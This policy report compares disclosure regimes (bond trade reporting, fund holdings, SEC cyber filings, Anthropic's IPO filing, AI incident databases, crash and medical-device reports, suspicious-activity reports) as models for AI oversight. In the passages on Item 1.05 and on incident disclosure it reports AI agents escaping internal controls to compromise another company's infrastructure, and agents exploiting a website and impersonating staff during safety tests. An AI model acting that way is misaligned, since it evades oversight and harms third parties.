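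Trade reporting had a similar effect in the market for mortgage-backed securities. Schultz and Song, in *Transparency and Dealer Networks*, found that institutional investors' trading costs fell after reporting began, most of all on trades with peripheral dealers. Those dealers then lost business, which suggests that secrecy had helped expensive dealers keep customers.

FINRA had the Phase 3B bond prices for more than two years before publishing them, and investors' costs fell further after it did. A regulator can use trade reports to look for misconduct, but it does not negotiate prices with dealers for investors.

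### Hiding the size of a large trade

Large trades were the hardest to publish. Suppose a dealer buys $40 million of one company's bonds from an insurer and has to find buyers for them. If everyone can see the size of the purchase, potential buyers know the dealer is under pressure to sell, so they offer less. The dealer expects this and pays the insurer less.

TRACE deals with this by hiding the exact size of large trades. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 12-39*, the public sees the price and time of every trade, but the exact size only up to a cap of $5 million for investment-grade bonds and $1 million for the rest. The $40 million purchase appears as "$5MM+", as would a purchase of $6 million. FINRA still receives the exact size.

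FINRA also tried delaying publication. In Phase 3B, trades of more than $1 million in bonds that traded less than once a day on average appeared two business days late if the bond was rated BB, and four days late if it was rated lower. FINRA dropped these delays in January 2006. In 2019, its *Regulatory Notice 19-12* proposed a trial with higher caps and a 48-hour delay for the largest trades, but FINRA's *TRACE Reporting Timeframes and Transparency Protocols* still lists the 2002 caps and immediate publication. For US government bonds, FINRA's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2023) provided for both capping large trade sizes and delaying publication of individual trades until the end of the day.

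Redaction failed for website certificates, but masking worked for bond trades because an investor checking a dealer's quote mainly needs the price, which stays visible. A compute report might be masked in the same way, with an entry such as "more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations". This would show that a model is above the EU's threshold without showing rivals how far above. It would not much help someone trying to work out how fast training runs are growing.

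### What funds hide in their holdings reports

Disclosure reveals the strategies of investment funds more directly. Since the 1970s, US law has required managers of large share portfolios, originally those of $100 million or more, to list their holdings every quarter on Form 13F, which is public. A rival can copy a fund's best ideas without paying for the research. Worse for the fund, a rival can notice that it is still buying a company's shares and buy some before it finishes, which pushes up the price of the rest.

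The main protection is a delay of up to 45 days after the quarter ends. A fund that bought shares on 2 January doesn't have to disclose them until the middle of May, when it has probably finished buying. But a purchase on 31 March can stay private for only 45 days, and some positions take much longer to build. A manager can ask the SEC for confidential treatment of these positions, leaving them out of the public list and reporting them to the SEC with the reasons for secrecy. The manager has to publish them in an amended report if the SEC refuses or when the agreed period ends.

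*Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) used those amendments to study the holdings funds had concealed. The hidden holdings outperformed those disclosed on time for up to 12 months, and took longer to build. They were disproportionately in companies facing events such as mergers, where private information is most valuable. Funds with large, risky portfolios and unconventional strategies asked for secrecy most often.

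These results support the funds' claim that they had something valuable to protect, rather than some other reason to hide a holding, such as embarrassment about a bad one. They also mean the public list was missing some of its most informative entries. The standard databases of fund holdings usually left out the late amendments, so anyone who judged hedge funds from those databases would have underrated their skill.

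AI developers who ask to keep parts of a record secret could face the same two conditions: the regulator sees the hidden part at once, and the public sees it later. The public can then check whether the secrecy was justified.

### Four business days to report a cyber incident

Companies have to announce some events on Form 8-K because quarterly reports would be too slow. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of that form has covered material cybersecurity incidents. A company has four business days to file a description of the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers the incident. The SEC's rule requires companies to make that decision without unreasonable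 delay, but they still have some discretion over when to make it.

The company can leave out technical details of its systems, its weaknesses and its planned response if disclosing them would get in the way of fixing the problem. If it does not yet know how much damage was done, it has to say so and add the information later. The company can delay publication if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that publishing would seriously endanger national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120.

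These exceptions suit investors, who want to know whether the company will lose money. They suit security staff at other companies much less, because those staff would need the omitted details to look for the same attack.

Public disclosure has also given attackers a new threat. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had not reported the break-in. The rule requiring such reports took effect a month later.

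Companies have used Item 1.05 sparingly. The compliance website compliancehub.wiki counts 80 cyber-related 8-K filings by 54 companies between December 2023 and early 2025, and only 26 of them were under Item 1.05. Companies can announce incidents under other items without declaring them material.

The rule's future is uncertain. Both Republican commissioners opposed it in 2023, and Republican appointees have since become the majority, according to the law firm DLA Piper on LexBlog. In April 2026, SIFMA and four other banking and securities associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly (*Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). The rule was still in force in mid-September, when Merken and Scarcella reviewed the disclosure rules that might apply to AI (*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026).

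Item 1.05 would miss many AI incidents, including serious ones:

- **Incidents too small to matter to investors.** If the invented hospital supplier were a large listed company, its leak might cost it too little to count as material.
- **Incidents at private companies.** The rule applies only to companies that already report to the SEC.
- **Harm to somebody else.** In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The rule is about threats to the reporting company's own systems and data, so an AI developer whose model breaks into another company may have nothing to report under it.
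- **Dangerous behaviour in testing.** Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers such behaviour may have no clear duty to publish it if there has been no data breach, harm to consumers or effect on investors.
- **Harm without a security failure**, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice while working exactly as its developer built it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

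A registration statement covers more, because the company has to describe whatever might materially affect the business. Anthropic's became an oversight record almost by accident. At first only the regulator could read it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft to the SEC, and the public version followed on 26 October.

Anthropic's own safety policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Roughly, the company meets it when it observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared what three successive versions of the filing told investors about this:

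- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had already missed one in this way. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

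Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public learned of an important safety decision through a paragraph written for prospective investors. Liability was probably part of the reason Anthropic disclosed it there. The company had told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Once it decided that it had, selling them shares without correcting the text would have been a legal risk. The SEC keeps each version online, so an outsider could compare them to see what had changed.

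Nobody outside Anthropic could check the decision itself. The company did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also stopped METR, an outside evaluator, from publishing Anthropic's forecasts and other material, through redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

The announcement was partly an admission, but Anthropic also had a reason to make it early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as a plan to have AI speed up the company's own research, with a warning that rivals will win if it fails. An investor who accepts that plan would see meeting the threshold as good news. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it does warn of "catastrophic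 or existential risks to humanity". But since companies list every risk they can think of, a general warning like this is weaker evidence than a specific statement that changed twice in 15 days.

The filing also gave outsiders some idea of Anthropic's computing plans. Rijo found commitments of about $895.4 billion in the 2 November version, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including about $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. These sums are owed over many years and do not show how much computing power went into any particular model.

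Anthropic had to publish all this because it wanted to sell shares to the public. It raised $81.3 billion by doing so that November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If it had stayed private, securities law would not have required a registration statement, and it could have made the same decision about its threshold without telling the public.

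## AI incident databases, automated-car crashes and medical devices

Securities law requires companies to describe what might hurt their investors. The public learns about harm to everyone else mostly through the press, and several groups collect that coverage into databases of AI incidents. In road transport and medicine, US regulators require companies to report crashes and malfunctions, and they publish much of what they receive. Anyone can read the databases and the published reports, but journalists and editors decide what goes into the databases, while the companies write the reports themselves.

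### How three databases find and check their cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) started in 2018 as what its founder calls "a humble spreadsheet" (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope.

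The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, some harm or near harm, and a source that supports all three. The AI must also have helped cause the event, which editors judge by whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, the event qualifies, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't.

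Editors check that a source supports the record but do not investigate whether the source is right, which is why many of the database's titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

The AIAAIC Repository works similarly but also includes controversies, such as Adobe's use of a competitor's images to train its image generator. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, tested how each database handled submissions by sending it an incident. Both reviewed submissions before publishing them. The databases shared only six data fields, and only premium members could see AIAAIC's data on harms.

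The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) draws on news coverage and takes no submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then classify each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly have led to harm) or irrelevant. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIM groups articles only within a rolling four-day window, so if a newspaper returns to a story a month later, AIM may list it as a second incident.

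| Database | How cases arrive | Who checks them | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public submissions and editors' own research | Human editors | Incident numbers up to 1828 by mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Human reviewers | 905 in May 2024 |
| AIM | Automatic search of the news | Language models | About 19,533 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |

These totals are not comparable. AIID's incident ID numbers only approximate how many incidents it contains, and AIM's total includes hazards and repeats. *Whose Risks Count?* gives a better idea of the scale. It merged all three databases, removed the hazards and grouped the duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of them, and AIM added 6,129 that the other two lacked.

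### Four filters between a harm and a database

Most harms never reach an AI incident database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event has to pass, and the first four apply before any editor sees a report.

The first is detection. Somebody has to notice the harm, which excludes harms that are slow or spread thinly across many people. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where few people speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so someone would have to compare thousands of decisions to find the pattern, and the lender may replace the model before anyone does.

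Incident databases only record harms that someone has attributed to AI, so they miss harms whose victims don't know that AI was involved. A rejected job applicant, for example, may assume that a person read the application. Lawsuits sometimes reveal such cases, but only if a claimant has the money and time to sue. In mid-2026, AIID added an allegation from a lawsuit that Eightfold's hiring tools had secretly scored applicants.

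Somebody also has to record the incident and keep the record. If a company deletes its agent logs after 30 days, an investigator who arrives in the third month may find nothing. Harm to people in remote or poor places often goes unrecorded because no regulator, court or newspaper was there to document it.

The fourth filter, disclosure, removes incidents that people know about but don't reveal. Governments may suppress incidents related to terrorism, and companies have obvious reasons to stay quiet. *Whose Risks Count?* examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with the SEC and found that the companies had reported only 33 in their filings. The invented hospital supplier's leak would pass the first three filters but not this one, unless the supplier, a hospital or a patient told someone outside.

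An organization that voluntarily discloses an incident may still leave out important information. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an account of AI agents that had tried to exploit its website and impersonated its staff during another company's safety tests. The account, listed as incident 1828 in the AI Incident Database, does not name the models because Epoch AI had not verified which ones were involved, so readers cannot tell whether a model they use behaved this way.

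An event has to pass all four filters to enter the database, so small differences in visibility multiply. Suppose one kind of harm has an 80% chance of passing each filter and another has a 30% chance. About 41% of the first kind would get through (0.8<sup>4</sup>), but only 0.8% of the second (0.3<sup>4</sup>). If both were equally common, the database would contain about fifty times as many cases of the first. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the bias is well documented. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to be most likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to articulate English speakers and least likely to include chronic harm to marginalised groups.

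The remaining two filters are whether the database picks up the report and whether the report fits the database's definition of an incident. A few people have a lot of influence at this stage. Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024 four named contributors had submitted about half of AIID's incidents. In AIAAIC, 47% of incidents concerned the United States alone.

### Why the counts are not rates

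The number of recorded incidents is the product of how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and what share of the harm gets recorded. A rising count could reflect an increase in any of the three.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these for conversations in which US users told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They classed a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. AIID contained two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025, an apparent sixfold increase.

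The estimate of the real numbers starts from OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It combines this with OpenAI's test results on how often its models responded badly, then extends both figures to other companies' chatbots according to their share of users.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
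| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

On these estimates, total harm grew while each conversation became safer. The finding that conversations became safer is quite uncertain, since it assumes that people use other chatbots as they use ChatGPT and that those chatbots respond equally well. After allowing for errors in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues put a weight of 58.6% on their conclusion that use was growing while harm per use fell. They put 9.8% on harm per use rising, and the rest on no clear trend. Still, a regulator who saw only the two and the twelve would not have known about the millions of conversations or the possible improvement.

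Editors' interests also affect the counts. Between May and July 2026, AIID added 148 incidents, at least 15 of which concerned Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election had prompted a search of the local press for earlier cases. The search recorded incidents that foreign newspapers had missed, but it showed very little about whether Kosovo has more incidents than its neighbours.

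Both AIID's editors and outside researchers warn against reading the counts as a measure of risk, but the counts reach more people than the warnings do. In TIME, Booth (2026) presented a 50% annual rise in AIID's reports as a sign that AI's potential for harm had become clearer. The OECD, by contrast, notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share doesn't measure the rate of harm either, because it depends on the amount of journalism about AI, which grows whenever a company releases a new model.

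*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIID itself, which published a blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline attributed a similar claim to a "study". McGregor, who co-wrote the paper, is in effect admitting that readers gave his organisation's blog more authority than it deserved.

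### Who uses the databases

McGregor modeled AIID on aviation's incident reporting, which helped make flying much safer. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists product managers, risk officers and engineers as its intended readers. An engineer planning a customer-service chatbot, for example, could use AIID to look up how earlier ones had gone wrong.

There is some evidence of interest in AI incident data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, invited McGregor to a workshop on AI incident management in May 2026. A conference talk on AIM, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes it as widely used by policymakers and researchers. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, and 95% said they would use sound analyses of incident trends. But the question was about analyses that mostly don't exist yet, and the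 respondents were likely to favour them.

Evidence that a developer changed a product because of a database entry is much harder to find. *Whose Risks Count?* lists several cases in which companies acted after an incident, such as Meta's closure of Facebook's face-recognition system in 2021, but they acted under pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

Researchers have made the clearest use of the databases, including to check what companies tell investors. For each of the 1,901 incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* checked whether the company's mandatory filings mentioned that type of risk before or after the event. Half of the incidents, though reported in the press, were of a type that the company never mentioned. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. A driver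 who crashes can sue the carmaker, but few people can sue over less reliable news.

The press is less reliable for routine events. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) between July 2014 and February 2025. More than half of the months had none, and reports arrived an average of 170 days after the event. Over the same period, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report every collision to the state and filed hundreds of reports. Abraham and colleagues concluded that no statistical correction of the press-based series was enough to show how the risk was developing without an expert to interpret it.

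Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a compulsory federal repository, with first-hand reports that officials could investigate. The United States already has a similar system for cars.

### What carmakers have to report

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, ordered more than 100 companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as Waymo's robotaxis, drive without a person's supervision, though a test vehicle may still carry a safety driver. Driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't exclude crashes in which the driver or the software switched the system off at the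 last moment.

Under the original order, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update ten days later. They reported minor crashes of automated vehicles monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets. Each row is one report, and the columns include the make and model, month, city, speed, weather and worst injury. The agency removes details that could identify people, such as the exact address.

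Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information:

- the version of the driving software;
- whether the car was operating in the conditions its maker designed the system for;
- the narrative, which is a written account of what happened.

Tesla routinely requested all three redactions. A reader of the spreadsheet could see that a Tesla on Autopilot had hit something at 60 miles an hour, but the narrative cell held only a redaction notice. Waymo generally left its narratives public, so a reader could learn, for example, that another driver had run into the back of a stationary robotaxi.

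The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing Tesla fields. In 2025 Tesla told the court that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software and hardware performed. This claim of strategic leakage is partly plausible for software versions, because a rival could match them to crashes and see which updates had helped. But customers deciding whether to trust the software would also like to know which versions were involved in crashes. The claim is weaker for the narratives, because Waymo competes in the same market and published its own.

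### What readers could and could not conclude

NHTSA's first release, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them in Teslas and 90 in Hondas. Many news reports led with Tesla's share, but Teslas sent crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. Tesla also had a large number of cars on the road with the system switched on. The release did not include the number of miles driven with the systems on.

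Outsiders could establish that a crash had happened, which company's system was on and how badly people were hurt. They could count deaths, follow up individual cases through police reports and lawsuits, and ask NHTSA why it had not acted. But they could not rank the manufacturers by safety or tell whether the system had caused a crash.

NHTSA could do more because it had the full reports and could demand further evidence. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's "Full Self-Driving" software was on, including one that killed a pedestrian. A journalist could have sorted the public data by weather, but without the narratives would have struggled to tell whether poor visibility contributed to the crashes.

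A mandatory report can also be false. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. The car's cameras had recorded the whole incident, so investigators could check Cruise's written account against the video, which few readers of the public spreadsheet could have done.

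NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only serious consequence was a towed car, and they have to report minor crashes of automated vehicles only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The new rules reduce paperwork, and the longer deadline may produce fuller first reports. But crash counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. If reported driver-assistance crashes fell in the second half of 2025, part of the drop came from the new definition.

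Two months later NHTSA began an audit of Tesla, which had filed some reports several months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed. Tesla had by then launched a robotaxi service in Austin, and its first crash reports from the service were published with the narratives hidden. The weaker order still gave NHTSA leads. In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation, of about 2.9 million Teslas, after complaints and crash reports about cars running red lights or entering the wrong lane.

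The press-based record remains useful even where reporting is compulsory, because the order covers only crashes. In 2026 AIID added reports of two Waymo robotaxis that put people in danger without hitting anything. One obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and the other drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix.

### The malfunction reports missing from MAUDE

Medical devices have a much older system. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties. The FDA removes patients' identities and publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which doctors, lawyers and journalists search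 for signs of problems.

For about twenty years, the FDA's MAUDE database had a large gap. The FDA allowed some manufacturers to send it periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of a separate report for each event. The exemption covered serious injuries and malfunctions but not deaths. It had the sensible purpose of saving staff from reading thousands of nearly identical reports. But the FDA did not put the summaries in MAUDE, and few doctors knew they existed.

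Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, was assisting in an operation when a surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He later searched MAUDE and found little sign of a problem. When he and a colleague surveyed other surgeons, more than two-thirds had seen a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News explained the discrepancy in March 2019. Manufacturers had sent at least 1.1 million reports to the unpublished system since 2016, covering about 100 kinds of device. In 2016 alone, the public MAUDE database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the unpublished system.

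The FDA wrote to doctors about staplers the day after Jewett's article, saying it had received more than 41,000 reports between 2011 and March 2018, including 366 of deaths. After the agency added the hidden summaries and the rest of 2018, the total was nearly 110,000, most of them reports of malfunctions. In June 2019 it ended the exemptions and released about 5.7 million old reports. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a stricter category, so manufacturers must now show the FDA evidence about a new model before selling it.

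The FDA had these reports all along and could have acted on them. Because the reports were secret, surgeons could not learn that their own experience was common, and no one outside the FDA could ask why it had not tightened the rules. Jewett's article probably hastened the changes, though the agency may already have been working on staplers.

Tesla's redactions did less damage in one respect than the omission of reports from MAUDE. The notice in the narrative column shows readers that something is missing, so the Washington Post knew what to sue for. A surgeon searching MAUDE saw 84 reports and had no reason to suspect there were 10,000 more. The FDA still lets manufacturers summarise many malfunctions, but it now publishes the summaries in MAUDE with the number of events each one covers. This saves its staff nearly as much time as the earlier system did.

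### Crashes per mile

Companies often object that raw reports can mislead the public, and they are right. The FDA warns that its MAUDE database cannot show how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and nobody reports how many times surgeons used the device successfully. Companies that report more thoroughly can also look worse than those that report less, as Tesla did beside carmakers whose vehicles sent no data back to them. McGregor adds that lawyers can use the same safety data in product-liability cases.

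Keeping the reports secret would remove the misleading comparison but wouldn't give anyone a better one. If every company reported the same events in the same fields, along with how much people used its product, readers could calculate a rate for each company.

Waymo publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver, and NHTSA's spreadsheet lists their crashes. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo used both to compare the first 56.7 million of these miles with human driving in the same cities, and reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo had an interest in the result, but outsiders can repeat most of the analysis and dispute its choice of human drivers for comparison. That is more useful than arguing about whether a raw count of 273 crashes is high.

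Crash counts can mislead as much with the wrong mileage figures as with none. For years, Tesla compared Autopilot's miles per crash with the average for all American driving, although people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. So regulators would have to ask for miles by type of road, or the equivalent in other fields. Some companies will call those figures commercially sensitive, and a new robotaxi firm might reasonably want a delay before rivals learn how many miles it drives in each city.

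Almost no such figures exist for chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues could estimate harmful conversations about suicide only because OpenAI had chosen to publish how many of its users have them. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot. California and the EU require confidential incident reports, and New York will require them from January 2027, but these reports cover individual serious events rather than ordinary use, so they will not provide the missing figures.

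## Suspicious-activity reports and company-ownership registers

Banks in the United States send the government millions of reports a year about customers they suspect of crime. The public cannot read these reports, and a bank that tells a customer about one breaks the law. Governments also keep registers of who really owns companies, which help investigators trace hidden money, and some have tried making these much more widely available. The EU opened its registers to everyone, but its highest court ruled in 2022 that this went too far.

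### What banks report and who can search it

US banks have to report every cash transaction above $10,000. Criminals learned to split large deposits into smaller ones, so in 1996 the authorities added the suspicious-activity report (SAR), which depends on the bank's judgement. Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that officials left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not rely on simple rules to avoid a report.

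The current rule, in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions of at least $5,000. A bank must file a report if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It has 30 days to file after first detecting the facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

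The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, which keeps them in a database with the cash reports. In the 2025 fiscal year, 464 federal, state and local agencies could search it directly, according to FinCEN. Some federal agencies have also built the data into their own systems, and those agencies ran 61.4 million of that year's 63.9 million searches.

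Many people can read suspicious-activity reports, even though the reports are secret. *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026), by the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, counted about 14,000 outside users with direct access in 2019. Another 11 agencies held complete copies, which about 35,000 people could use. FinCEN had no record of why it began handing out copies or how it had weighed each agency's request, and it had never checked whether the agencies still needed them. FinCEN accepted the audit's recommendations and now requires a reassessment every five years.

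### The case for secrecy

Suspicious-activity reports are secret partly because a launderer who learned of one could empty the account before investigators acted. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators, adds that disclosure could discourage banks from reporting and endanger the people who file.

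Secrecy also protects customers who have done nothing wrong. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010) describes SARs as generally "unproven reports", and some are wrong. Takáts mentions a false one about Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate. If SARs were public, millions of people would come under suspicion without a trial where they could clear their names.

Bank employees can also write frankly in SARs because federal law protects banks from liability for what they report. An employee can write that a customer's explanation makes no sense without having to prove it in court. FinCEN describes a case in which people sued a bank for defamation, claiming it had wrongly accused them of illegal lending in a SAR. They could not ask for the SAR itself, so they asked for the bank's other communications with law enforcement. Federal regulators filed a brief supporting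 the bank.

FinCEN also tells banks to keep it confidential when they have not filed a SAR, because disclosing this could reveal the SARs they have filed. Suppose someone suing a bank asks for its papers on companies A, B and C, and the bank has filed a SAR only on A. If the bank hands over everything on B and C but refuses to discuss A, the other side can guess why.

But the facts behind a SAR are not secret. A bank may tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud, or ask where some money came from, as long as it doesn't reveal that it filed a report. FinCEN accepts that a well-informed customer may work out that there was one. Under a similar rule, the invented hospital supplier's report to a regulator would stay confidential, but the supplier could still tell the hospitals and patients what had happened.

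### How many reports investigators use

FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Banks and other deposit-taking institutions filed 2.8 million of them. FinCEN's yearly figures don't show how many reports anyone read, so the evidence on their use is indirect. Most of the people who collected that evidence had a stake in what it showed.

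The lowest figure comes from the banks, which pay for the system. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 members of a banking lobby group, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Among the banks that kept count, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. This understates how many reports were useful, because an investigator can learn what they need from a SAR without contacting the bank.

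The highest figures come from surveys of users. More than 72% of staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that they had used bank reports. In FinCEN's own survey of about 1,400 users, 86% said the data had helped them open a new investigation or examination. These figures may be too high, because people who answer a survey about a free tool are likely to be the ones who use it.

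Case records from the tax agency's criminal investigators are more informative:

- In 88.6% of the cases they opened in 2025, the main subject appeared in at least one bank report of some kind.
- A bank report started 11.7% of their investigations. SARs accounted for about nine-tenths of these, so roughly one investigation in ten began with a SAR.

In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) argues that the system does not work because it led to only an estimated 275 investigations. That estimate covers one agency and counts only investigations that began with a SAR, while most of the 28.7 million reports are routine cash reports. Counting investigations that began with any bank report would give about 308 by the same method. The argument still has some force. Anthony argues that if investigators mainly look up people they already suspect, they could get a warrant for those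 people's bank records instead.

SARs therefore seem to work better as records for investigators to search than as alerts. A report that nobody opens for three years can still supply the account number that solves a case. But banks rarely learn which reports helped. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law-enforcement agencies usually don't track this, so FinCEN can't tell the banks, and they have little information to help them write fewer and better reports.

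### Why heavy fines can make reports worthless

Takáts built the first formal economic model of this kind of reporting. The government can fine a bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be money laundering, but never for reporting an honest customer. The bank can't be certain whether any transaction is laundering, and the model assumes that its report conveys only that the transaction is suspicious, not how suspicious.

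Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its checks are right 90% of the time:

| | Laundering | Legal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks suspicious | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Looks ordinary | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

If the bank reports only the suspicious-looking transfers, one report in twelve describes real laundering, compared with one in a hundred if it picked transfers at random.

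The bank also has to decide what to do about the ordinary-looking transfers. It will report these as well if the fine it expects for silence exceeds the cost of a report:

β × I × F > c

Here β is the chance that an ordinary-looking transfer is laundering (10 in 8,920, or 1 in 892), I is the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, F is the fine, and c is the cost of filing a report. If I is 10% and c is $50, the bank starts reporting every transfer once the fine exceeds $446,000. The government then receives 10,000 reports, of which one in a hundred is laundering, and has learned nothing about which transfers to investigate.

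A fine can also be too low. If checking a transfer costs $5, checking all 10,000 costs $50,000, and filing 1,080 reports costs another $54,000. This saves the bank nine fines on average, since the government would otherwise have uncovered a tenth of the 90 cases. Checking and reporting therefore save the bank money only if the fine is above about $11,600. If the fine is between the two limits, the bank files the reports that investigators want.

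These numbers are invented, and in the full model the government also adjusts how hard it investigates. In that model, the more harm laundering does, the lower the fine should be, because the government investigates serious crimes harder. That already raises the bank's chance of being caught, so adding a large fine leads the bank to report everything. Takáts recommends lower fines and, if necessary, a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the upper limit to $892,000.

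US history up to 2004 fits the model. FinCEN's fines for failures to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The yearly number of SARs from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. But prosecutors had other reasons to change their priorities after the attacks of September 2001, so this is weak evidence that the extra reports caused the decline.

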